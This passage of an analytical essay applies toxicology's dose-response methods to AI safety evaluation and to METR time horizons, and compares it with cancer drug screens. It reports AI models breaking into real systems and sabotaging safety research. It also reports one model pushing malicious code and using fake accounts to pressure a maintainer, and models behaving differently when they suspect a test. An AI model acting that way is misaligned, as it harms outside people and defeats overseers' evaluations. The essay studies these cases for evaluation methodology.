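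Next, the assessor checks whether the data can support an estimate. If even the lowest dose produces the maximum response, the data contain almost no information about small effects. High doses can also mislead. In a study of lasiocarpine, a plant toxin, all the female rats on the highest dose had died by week 69. That group had fewer tumours than the groups on lower doses, presumably because the rats died before tumours could develop. EFSA lets assessors drop a high dose if another effect has clearly distorted the response and they document why. An evaluator can drop steering strengths that produce gibberish for the same reason.

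The assessor then fits several formulas and averages them, giving more weight to those better supported by the data. EFSA uses eight for quantal harms, including the Hill curve. The BMD is the dose at which the averaged curve reaches the benchmark response, and the BMDL is the lower limit of its interval. Regulators normally use the BMDL as the reference point for setting a limit.

On the invented curve, the true BMD for 10% extra risk is 16 × (1/9)^(1/2), or 5.3. The table shows roughly what an evaluator would find with different numbers of prompts. For simplicity, the evaluator fits only the correct formula when calculating the BMDLs.

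| Prompts per dose | Most likely NOAEL | True extra risk at the NOAEL | Typical BMDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 20% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.9% | 3.7 |
| 300 | 2 | 1.5% | 4.6 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.4% | 5.1 |

More testing lowers the NOAEL but raises the BMDL, so using the benchmark dose gives evaluators a reason to collect more data. In the last two rows the BMDL is also higher than the NOAEL, because it allows 10% extra risk however large the study is. Someone who wants less risk has to choose a smaller benchmark response.

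For a graded harm, the benchmark response is usually a percentage change from the untreated level. In a hypothetical example from Hardy and colleagues, the fitted curve starts at 8.7 and reaches 9.14, a 5% increase, at a dose of 21.5. The lower limit on that dose is 18. Under the 2022 guidance, assessors should choose a change that matters biologically. If they can't justify such a change for an effect, they should not base a safe intake on that effect.

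### What Europe changed, and what the United States does

EFSA already preferred the benchmark dose in 2009 and recommended averaging several formulas in 2017. The main change in 2022 was the switch to Bayesian statistics. Assessors now assign probabilities to the formulas and their parameter values beforehand, then update them with the data. The BMDL is then the dose with a 5% probability that the true BMD is lower. The older confidence limit meant only that, over many repeated studies, about 5% of such limits would lie above the true value.

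EFSA also wanted to use information from earlier studies, avoid slow bootstrap calculations, and bring its methods closer to those of the World Health Organization and other agencies. The two approaches gave similar results on the examples that More and colleagues reanalysed. The choice of approach matters more when data are poor. In one example, every tested dose produced close to the maximum effect, and the upper limit of the BMD was more than 70 times the lower. Prior information about the BMD narrowed the interval, but More and colleagues warn that a wrong prior would bias the result.

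The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls the reference point a "point of departure". Its software also offers Bayesian averaging for quantal data, but its 2012 technical guidance is based on choosing a single formula. If the adequate formulas give similar BMDLs, the assessor uses the one with the lowest AIC, otherwise the one with the lowest BMDL. The standard benchmark response for quantal harms is again 10% extra risk, and for graded harms it is often one standard deviation of the control group.

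There is still no settled rule for when a BMDL is too uncertain to use. EFSA adapted its warning signs from the EPA's, such as a BMD more than 20 times the BMDL or an upper limit more than 50 times the lower. More and colleagues concede that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis and that nobody has tested them systematically. If a BMDL is too uncertain, they allow assessors to use the most likely BMD or even the NOAEL instead, but discourage changing the benchmark response afterwards to get a better-looking answer.

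### Does harm start at a threshold?

For many harms, toxicologists assume a threshold below which the body copes with the chemical. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, they widely assume that any exposure carries some risk. EFSA therefore sets no safe intake for these chemicals and instead reports the margin of exposure, the BMDL divided by the amount people actually consume. The EPA's default for such chemicals is to draw a straight line from the point of departure down to zero:

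extra risk at dose x = 0.10 × x / BMDL

With the BMDL of 4.6 from the table, the line predicts an extra risk of 0.22% at dose 0.1, while the true Hill curve gives 0.004%. These estimates differ more than 50-fold, and because the dose is far below any the evaluator tested, choosing between them requires theory or much more data.

The best argument for proportional risk applies when a treatment adds to a process that already causes harm without it. The untreated case is then already partway up the curve, and a small dose moves it a little further. Steering may well work like this. If the rate of harmful answers is a logistic function of the steering strength α, its slope at α = 0 is k × p(1 − p), where p is the unsteered rate and k is a constant. That slope is zero only if the unsteered model always or never gives harmful answers. By contrast, a Hill curve with a Hill coefficient of 2 is flat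 at dose zero.

Individual prompts can still have thresholds under greedy decoding. But some of these thresholds may be so low that almost any dose changes the output, and then the curve averaged over prompts has no threshold.

An evaluator who ran about 56,000 prompts at each of two doses, 0 and 0.1, would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise that the straight line predicts. An experiment of that size would not be feasible with rats.

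*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, March 2026) shows how not to read a limit on harm from a curve. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents in a residential facility where an authority figure becomes increasingly coercive. The dose was the share of agents with a safety prompt, which told them to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people. The largest experiment had 1,174 runs in 16 languages, with shares of 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100%. One measured response was a "dissociation index", meant to capture agents that talk about safety without acting on it. This index rose with the dose in 15 of the 16 languages.

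Fukui looked for a threshold by comparing a straight line with one that bends at 50%, and decided beforehand that an AIC improvement of more than 2 would support the bend. The improvement was −1.9 for the dissociation index and 1.5 for a second index, which measured "collective pathology". Fukui concluded that there is "no safe dose" and that every increase in the dose brings a proportional increase in dissociation.

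The data cannot support that. A bend adds one parameter, so one that did not improve the fit would score −2, and a score of −1.9 means only that a bend at 50% did not help. The score of 1.5 is weak evidence for a bend. More importantly, any safe dose would be low, and the experiment tested none between 0 and 30%. One or two agents with the safety prompt might have had no effect, and a test for a bend at 50% would be unlikely to reveal that.

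The index is a bigger problem than the missing doses. It rises when agents use more protective language and less sexual language, and a prompt about refusing coercion should cause both. It also rises with private monologue, the only one of its three parts that could be a sign of trouble. If each prompted agent follows its prompt, the index will rise roughly in proportion to the number of prompted agents, even if there is no harm.

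A dose may be acceptable even if the curve is a straight line. If harm rises in proportion to the dose, a tenth of the dose causes a tenth of the harm, and someone still has to decide whether that much harm is tolerable.

### What zero failures can show

Many safety evaluations have no dose. The evaluator tests a model as it will be released and reports that nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

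p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Trials with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

A developer that runs 50 trials on a model that fails 1% of the time will usually see no failures. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

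In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four Claude models as research agents in a suite of 297 scenarios, and none sabotaged the research unprompted. If the scenarios count as 297 independent trials, each model's sabotage rate is below about 1.0%. But the scenarios vary a few features, such as the motive for the research and whether it threatens the model, so many of them probably resemble each other. If they amount to only 50 independent trials, the bound rises to 5.8%. Either bound applies only to situations like those in the suite, and UK AISI says the result does not show that models will never sabotage safety work.

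UK AISI also gave the models transcripts in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Toxicologists similarly use high doses to see an effect in a few dozen animals. They can then use a dose–response curve to estimate the effect at lower doses, but UK AISI says the link between continuing sabotage and starting it is unclear.

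Some failures are too rare for tests of this size to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a 300-trial test would have a more than 99% chance of finding no cases. (Anthropic later found a fourth case in transcripts that the scan had missed.) But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a UK AISI security test in July 2026. The two rates don't conflict, because the models, tasks and internet access differed, but they show that a bound measured under one set of conditions is a poor guide to the rate under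 another.

### What a benchmark-dose report would state

When a model does have a dose, such as a steering strength or a number of poisoned documents, an evaluator could publish a benchmark dose. For the invented example with 300 prompts per dose, the report might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful answers, scored by a judge model that people checked at several doses |
| Dose | Steering strengths 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with the vector's length and the size of the activations |
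| Cases | 300 separate prompts per dose, and how the evaluator chose them |
| Rate at dose zero | 2% |
| Tolerated increase | 1% extra risk, who chose it and why |
| Benchmark dose | 1.6 (90% interval 1.2 to 2.2) |
| Formulas | Those fitted, and the weight of each |
| Limits | Attacks not tested, and how often the model appeared to recognise the test |

The reference point here is 1.2. The interval again assumes the evaluator knows the right formula, so averaging several formulas would probably widen it. The rate at dose zero needs its own row because extra risk measures only the increase over that rate, so a model that was already harmful before steering could still have a high benchmark dose.

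The example uses 1% extra risk because the usual 10% has little to do with how much risk people should tolerate. EFSA adopted 10% because it is about the smallest increase that most animal studies can detect. Prompts are much cheaper than animals, so an evaluator can run enough of them to detect a smaller increase, and would have to for a severe harm. If a model's evaluation has no dose, the evaluator would report the failure rate, its upper bound and the tolerated rate.

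### When someone else chooses the dose

Attackers look for the prompts on which a model is weakest, whereas chemical exposure is not aimed at the people it can hurt most. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests.

An average failure rate is misleading simply because an attacker can try repeatedly. After 300 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 1% is still just about plausible. At that rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 trials without a failure to establish. Even then, the result would apply only to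 an attacker who picks prompts at random from the same collection as the evaluator, and an attacker who learns from each unsuccessful attempt will do better.

An evaluator can treat the attacker's effort as the dose and plot success against the number of attempts or the computing time spent. This is closer to the real risk, but a better attack moves the whole curve, so any limit read from it should be reported with a date and could be obsolete within months.

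### When the model recognises the test

Unlike rats, language models may behave differently because they suspect that a study is about safety. In the worst of the July 2026 runs, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It had described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

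In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run in a simulation, in what amounts to a dose–response experiment. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and varied the number of edits. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with 16 edits. The ED50 for the model's stated judgement was therefore about four edits, while the ED50 for stopping the attack was not reached in the tested range. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (95% interval 4% to 30%).

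An evaluation based only on asking Mythos 5 about its judgement would therefore have missed the behaviour. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people, although for some of them the gap between answers and actions depended on how Järviniemi and colleagues phrased the question.

The newer Claude Opus 5.5 rarely attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour.

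These results suggest that awareness can bias a test in either direction. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation and used that to justify attacking them, whereas Opus 5.5 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. An evaluator can't correct for a bias without knowing its direction. Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, but good behaviour in such a test remains hard to interpret.

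The problem is also becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an analysis of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for earlier models. It criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the awareness changed behaviour. If an evaluator discarded 43% of 300 clean trials because of such awareness, 171 would remain and the upper bound would rise from 1.0% to 1.7%. This increase is small, but the calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise safe and dangerous situations as tests. If it recognises mostly the dangerous ones, the remaining trials give no useful bound.

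### Safety factors without a track record

To set a limit for people, toxicologists divide the BMDL from a rat study by uncertainty factors, usually 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans. A BMDL of 50 milligrams per kilogram then becomes a limit of 0.5. EFSA applies the same factors whether the reference point is a BMDL or a NOAEL. The factors are rough, but toxicologists can check them against many substances studied in both animals and people.

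Machine learning has no comparable record of how a limit measured in a test relates to one in real use. Pinto's chat and agent experiments are a small start. In all six cases that passed the validity check, the EC50 in the agent setting was more than a third of the EC50 in chat, so dividing the chat value by 3 would have given a number below the agent value. But there is no reason to expect a factor of 3 to work for a different harm or a much larger model. Justifying a factor would require paired measurements, before and after release, for many models and harms. Until developers publish these, dividing a model's BMDL by 100, as toxicologists do, would lack the evidence that supports the practice in toxicology.

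### Why state a tolerated risk at all?

Reporting "no failures observed" instead of a benchmark dose does not avoid any of the limitations above. Attackers can still search for failures that the test missed, and a model can still recognise that it is being tested. A developer that releases a model after 300 trials without a failure has also implicitly accepted a failure rate of up to about 1%.

Stating the tolerated risk lets other people object to it. They might accept 1% for rude answers but not for help with a weapon. Using the cautious end of the interval as the limit also gives a developer with little data a stricter limit, whereas a "none observed" rule is easier to pass with less data.

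A benchmark dose estimated from ordinary use can still show that a dose is too risky when attackers are present, though not that it is safe. An attacker can always use the model as ordinary users do, so an attacker can cause at least as much harm. If ordinary prompts already exceed the tolerated risk at some dose, the developer can rule that dose out without testing any attacks.

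## Is an AI agent's 50% time horizon an EC50?

METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the 50% time horizon in 2025, and people now widely cite it as evidence of how fast AI is improving. It has the same mathematical form as an ED50, so the checks pharmacologists usually run on an ED50 also apply to it.

### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software engineering and research. METR timed skilled people on the tasks, ran AI agents on them, and fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results to find its horizon.

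METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the human times come from contractors who average about five years' experience, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

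A research note on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve. With t for the task's length, t50 for the horizon and n for the slope, it becomes

success = 1 / (1 + (t/t50)^n).

This is the 4PL for a quantal response, with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and a Hill slope of −n, so success falls as tasks get longer. The dose at its midpoint, t50, is the ED50. For any success rate p, rearranging gives (t/t50)^n = 1/p − 1. At p = 0.8 the right-hand side is 1/4, so

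t80 = t50 × (1/4)^(1/n).

If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, then 4^(1/n) = 5 and n = ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. If the curve is fitted to base-2 logarithms of task length, the reported slope is n ln 2, or about 0.60. When n is 0.86, success falls from 90% to 10% over a 165-fold range of task lengths, which is a shallow curve by pharmacological standards.

The table applies the formula to three agents. The first two rows use METR's 2025 figures, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is worked back from an adjustment in METR's note.

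| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope n |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 0.59 |

Newer agents have much longer horizons. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR earlier estimated a long-run doubling time of six or seven months.

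### Are any tasks long enough?

The longest task in the January suite is 30 hours, so under the Assay Guidance Manual's reporting rule METR would have to report a 40-hour horizon as ">30 hours". METR was stricter when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, posting a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is inside both limits but still has little support. The fitted curve predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, so more than a third of the curve's height lies beyond the longest task. The curve's lower bend would be at about 110 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the formula and is best read as "above 30 hours". Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours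 literally either.

METR's February progress report (METR, 2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update did so. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate the curve, but because the human times for these tasks are estimates, there is more uncertainty about where each task belongs on the horizontal axis.

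### Does success start at 100%?

METR's formula fixes the ceiling at 1, so it predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. A few such failures are very unlikely under a steep curve, so the fit flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR showed that improving an agent's results can lower its 50% time horizon. When it changed Opus 4.6's results to a perfect record on every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A pharmacologist who saw an EC50 move like that would suspect the curve's fixed plateau as the cause.

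METR tried remedies including a lower ceiling of 0.995, curves with thicker tails, and several fits with no formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter formula as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) concedes this in a January note on the limits of the measure. It says it would prefer a flexible curve but has too few tasks to fit many more parameters.

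The ceiling on scores matters even more for horizons at high success rates. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no agent can score above 98%, so every agent's 99% horizon is zero.

### Can two horizons have one ratio?

"Agent B has five times the horizon of agent A" is a statement of relative potency, and it holds at every success rate only if the two curves are parallel. In the table, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.2 times GPT-5's at 50% success but 2.8 times at 80%. Part of the difference between these ratios may come from changes in METR's methods, because the GPT-5 figures predate the larger suite and a correction to the fitting program.

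A test by METR gives better evidence that the difference in slopes is mostly noise. METR fitted a version in which all agents share one slope, and tested each version by how well it predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The shared slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and a slope of about 0.84. The test shows that estimating each slope separately adds more error than it removes, though the true slopes may still differ. This is a good reason to use a shared slope when comparing agents, and the ratio of two agents' horizons is then the same at every success rate.

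*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one, and finds that it doubles every 1.9 months rather than every 6.8. Comparing agents with people at equal reliability is a sensible aim, but the crossing point is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the slopes of the two curves. If people succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks, with a slope of 0.4, and an agent does so on 4-hour tasks, the curves cross at about 80 minutes when the agent's slope is 0.9 and at 15 minutes when it is 0.6. The human curve is also suspect, because METR says its contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

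### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. This order is right because repeated attempts at one task add little information. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on each mixed task were 50%, the correlation between attempts would be 2/3 and the design effect for six attempts would be 4.3. Six attempts at one task would then give about as much information as 1.4 independent attempts.

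The intervals usually extend about a factor of two in each direction. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.8 hours, with an interval of 1.8 to 20.4 hours. METR then enlarged the task suite and corrected the fit. By October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file listed an estimate of about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate hardly changed, but the ratio of the interval's upper bound to its lower bound fell from about 11 to about 4.

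Resampling shows how the horizon might vary with another draw of similar tasks, but not with different kinds of task. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still inside the interval. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five tasks that reward optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation tasks.

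The intervals also leave out error in the human times. Pharmacologists can weigh a dose, but a task's length has to be estimated from human attempts or expert guesses. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) found the easy version of a task listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the METR paper, replied under the post that good tasks are very expensive to make, so METR had built the fewest that would give acceptable error bars.

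This kind of noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest agents, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR stresses that the true correction could be anything from zero to 60%.

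Leaving out failed human attempts biases the horizon the other way. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes longer than that, so the recorded time is a censored value. METR excludes these attempts because people can fail for unrelated reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including them raises horizons by 28–47%. Nobody has combined this with METR's noise correction, so even the direction of the net error is unknown.

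The trend is much more robust than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels when one horizon is divided by another, just as differences between laboratories partly cancel in a relative potency. An error that grew with task length would not cancel. This is a concern because the longest tasks most often lack measured times, and METR acknowledges in its January note that this could distort its picture of the acceleration in 2025.

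### A difficulty, not a dose

Task length is a measure of difficulty, not a treatment, so METR's curve compares different tasks, and tasks of equal length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. Chaining short tasks together would not solve this problem, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Item response theory, which exam boards use to score tests, was built for this situation. It gives every candidate an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates both from the full table of right and wrong answers. In the Rasch model, its simplest form, the log-odds of a right answer depend only on the gap between the two. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a model of this type to METR's data on 26 AIs:

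log-odds of success = α − βθ, where θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect.

Here α is the AI's ability, β is a slope shared by all AIs, and θ is the task's difficulty. A smooth curve f predicts difficulty from task length, and the other two terms let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. If f is a straight line and the other two terms are zero, the model reduces to METR's formula with a shared slope. The horizon is then the length at which the predicted difficulty equals the AI's ability.

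The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in capability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, and the flat stretch is an example.

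Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted held-out results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their scores. Most of the gain came from older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs the curves nearly coincide, so the model barely changes the horizons of recent AIs. Nguyen and Fithian warn, though, that f could flatten or steepen again among longer tasks, and that checks on a straight-line model would not detect such a change.

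Their oddest finding is that the abilities (α), after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's figure may therefore measure general ability on the suite better than it measures the task length at which the success rate drops to half, which would make it more like an exam score expressed in hours than an ED50.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) makes a harsher criticism, also based on variation among tasks of equal length. It argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that allowing for harder tasks cuts the 80% horizon about tenfold. That reduction looks too large. One of METR's fits, which assumes no formula for the curve, averages success over hard and easy tasks of similar length, and it puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at nearly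 the same value as the logistic curve does.

AI capability can also be measured without using human task times. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The index avoids the problems of timing people, but its units have no meaning outside the index.

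### Outside the suite

An EC50 measured in one tissue is a poor guide to the EC50 in another, and METR reports a similar problem with time horizons, which were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. METR also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a freelance software task's price and a model's success at it, a result METR can't explain.

METR is reassured by finding similar exponential trends in several domains. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer, objected in a comment there that the benchmarks behind those trends share METR's faults, including guessed human times and tasks that AI companies train for. METR partly agrees. Any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is hard to build such tasks without overstating real-world performance. The November update includes tests of work that needs more judgement.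 In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's METR figures were converted from Epoch's index, not measured, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But a gap this large between tidy test tasks and real projects is consistent with METR's own warnings, and it is a serious problem for forecasts that treat the two as the same.

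A 50% horizon of a week also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over a week's work. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.86, the 98% horizon given by the formula is only about 26 minutes. If the agent's true ceiling is below 98%, it can't reach that success rate on tasks of any length.

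## Why do laboratories measure different curves for the same drug?

Two laboratories often get different dose–response curves even when they test the same drug on the same kind of cell. Pharmacologists have spent more than a decade working out why. Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because they too differ in their doses, measuring instruments and undocumented habits.

### Two cancer screens that disagreed

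In 2012 two projects published large screens of cancer drugs on cell lines, populations of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. The Wellcome Trust Sanger Institute and Massachusetts General Hospital tested the drugs for the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer (GDSC) project. The Broad Institute ran the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia (CCLE). The goal of both was to find genetic features that predict which tumours a drug will work on.

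In 2013 Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues compared the 15 drugs and 471 cell lines that the GDSC and CCLE screens had in common. The measurements of gene expression (how active each gene is) agreed well, but those of drug response did not. As a result, only four of the nine predictors that had worked within GDSC also worked in CCLE, on the same cell lines and drugs.

The screens' investigators replied in 2015 that agreement was reasonable for 67% of the drugs they could evaluate. Haibe-Kains's group responded in *Assessment of pharmacogenomic agreement* (Safikhani, El-Hachem and colleagues, 2016). They pointed out that the 67% combined several tests, so a drug could fail one and still count as agreeing. The correlation between the screens was above 0.5 for 8 of the 15 drugs when measured by IC50, and for 6 when measured by area under the curve. The group also objected that the investigators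 had not set a threshold for agreement in advance. Under guidelines for gene expression, the correlation between laboratories should be at least 0.8, and only nilotinib reached that.

Accounts differ on which side's analysis is stricter. Safikhani and colleagues call their own "stringent", while *Discordancy Partitioning for Validating Potentially Inconsistent Pharmacogenomic Studies* uses the word for the other side's reply.

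Correlations between laboratories are hard to interpret partly because they depend on how much the cell lines differ as well as on how accurately the laboratories measure. Suppose two laboratories each measure a drug's average effect with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points across cell lines, the expected correlation is 20²/(20² + 5²), or 0.94. If the drug does little and the true effects have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the expected correlation falls to 0.50, although both laboratories are as accurate as before.

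Safikhani, Smirnov and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting inconsistency in large pharmacogenomic studies*, addressed this objection with newer data on 698 shared cell lines. Three of the 15 drugs worked on too few cell lines to judge agreement. Five showed moderate to good agreement on the measure that gave the best result for each drug, and the other seven did not. (The paper reports eight, but that would make 16 drugs.) Choosing the best measure for each drug favours agreement, so the remaining disagreement is hard to dismiss.

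Keeping only the cell lines that were sensitive in at least one screen would lower the correlation even between two good sets of measurements, because it removes every cell line that both screens agreed was insensitive. When they applied this rule, agreement fell for most drugs. That fall is weaker evidence of serious inconsistency than they took it to be.

### Curve fitting was not the main cause

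The two projects had fitted their curves differently, so Safikhani and colleagues refitted both sets of responses with the same three-parameter Hill curve. The new IC50s and areas had a rank correlation above 0.93 with the values each project had published. Differences in curve fitting therefore could not be the main reason the projects disagreed.

One cause was the range of doses. CCLE tested every drug at eight doses from 0.0025 to 8 micromolar. GDSC used nine doses that covered a 256-fold range, with a different range for each drug. The area under a curve depends on where the doses stop. *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies* (Pozdeyev, Yoo and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for one cell line treated with crizotinib, the same fitted curve had an area of 0.58 over CCLE's doses and 0.13 over GDSC's.

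Pozdeyev and colleagues therefore fitted each curve to all its data but calculated the area only over the doses that both screens had tested. For 6 of the 15 drugs, the correlation between GDSC and CCLE was more than 0.1 higher than in earlier analyses. Across all drugs together, it was 0.69. The Broad Institute ran both CCLE and a third screen using the same assay, and the correlation between those two was 0.82.

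The screens also treated incomplete curves differently. If a drug did not reach 50% inhibition, CCLE recorded the IC50 as 8 micromolar, its highest dose, while GDSC extrapolated. The 2015 reply treated both datasets the same way by capping every IC50 at GDSC's highest dose. Pozdeyev and colleagues object that for the drugs with the best correlations, up to 98% of the values were then caps and not measurements. This is a good reason to distrust the size of those correlations, though the agreement between the screens may be real. For example, both found that nilotinib works on the few cell lines with the genetic fusion it was designed to target.

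Differences in method cannot explain all of the disagreement. GDSC had tested two drugs at both of its sites with the same protocol, and the correlations between sites were only 0.57 and 0.39. The 0.39 may understate how well the sites agreed. When Safikhani and colleagues compared whole curves, the two sites' results for that drug were more similar to each other than to the results for other drugs.

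### Correcting for growth

Cancer drugs are usually tested on cells that are still dividing. A laboratory typically adds the drug, waits three days, and calculates the number of living cells as a fraction of the number in an untreated control. This fraction depends on how often the control cells divided during those three days.

Suppose a drug halves the growth rate. If the control doubles once, the treated cells grow by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, and end at 71% of the control count. If the control doubles three times, the treated cells grow 2.83-fold while the control grows 8-fold, so they end at 35%. The drug slows growth equally in both cases, but a researcher using a 50% cut-off would call the first cells resistant and the second sensitive.

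The growth-rate correction compares rates instead of final counts:

GR(c) = 2^(k(c)/k(0)) − 1

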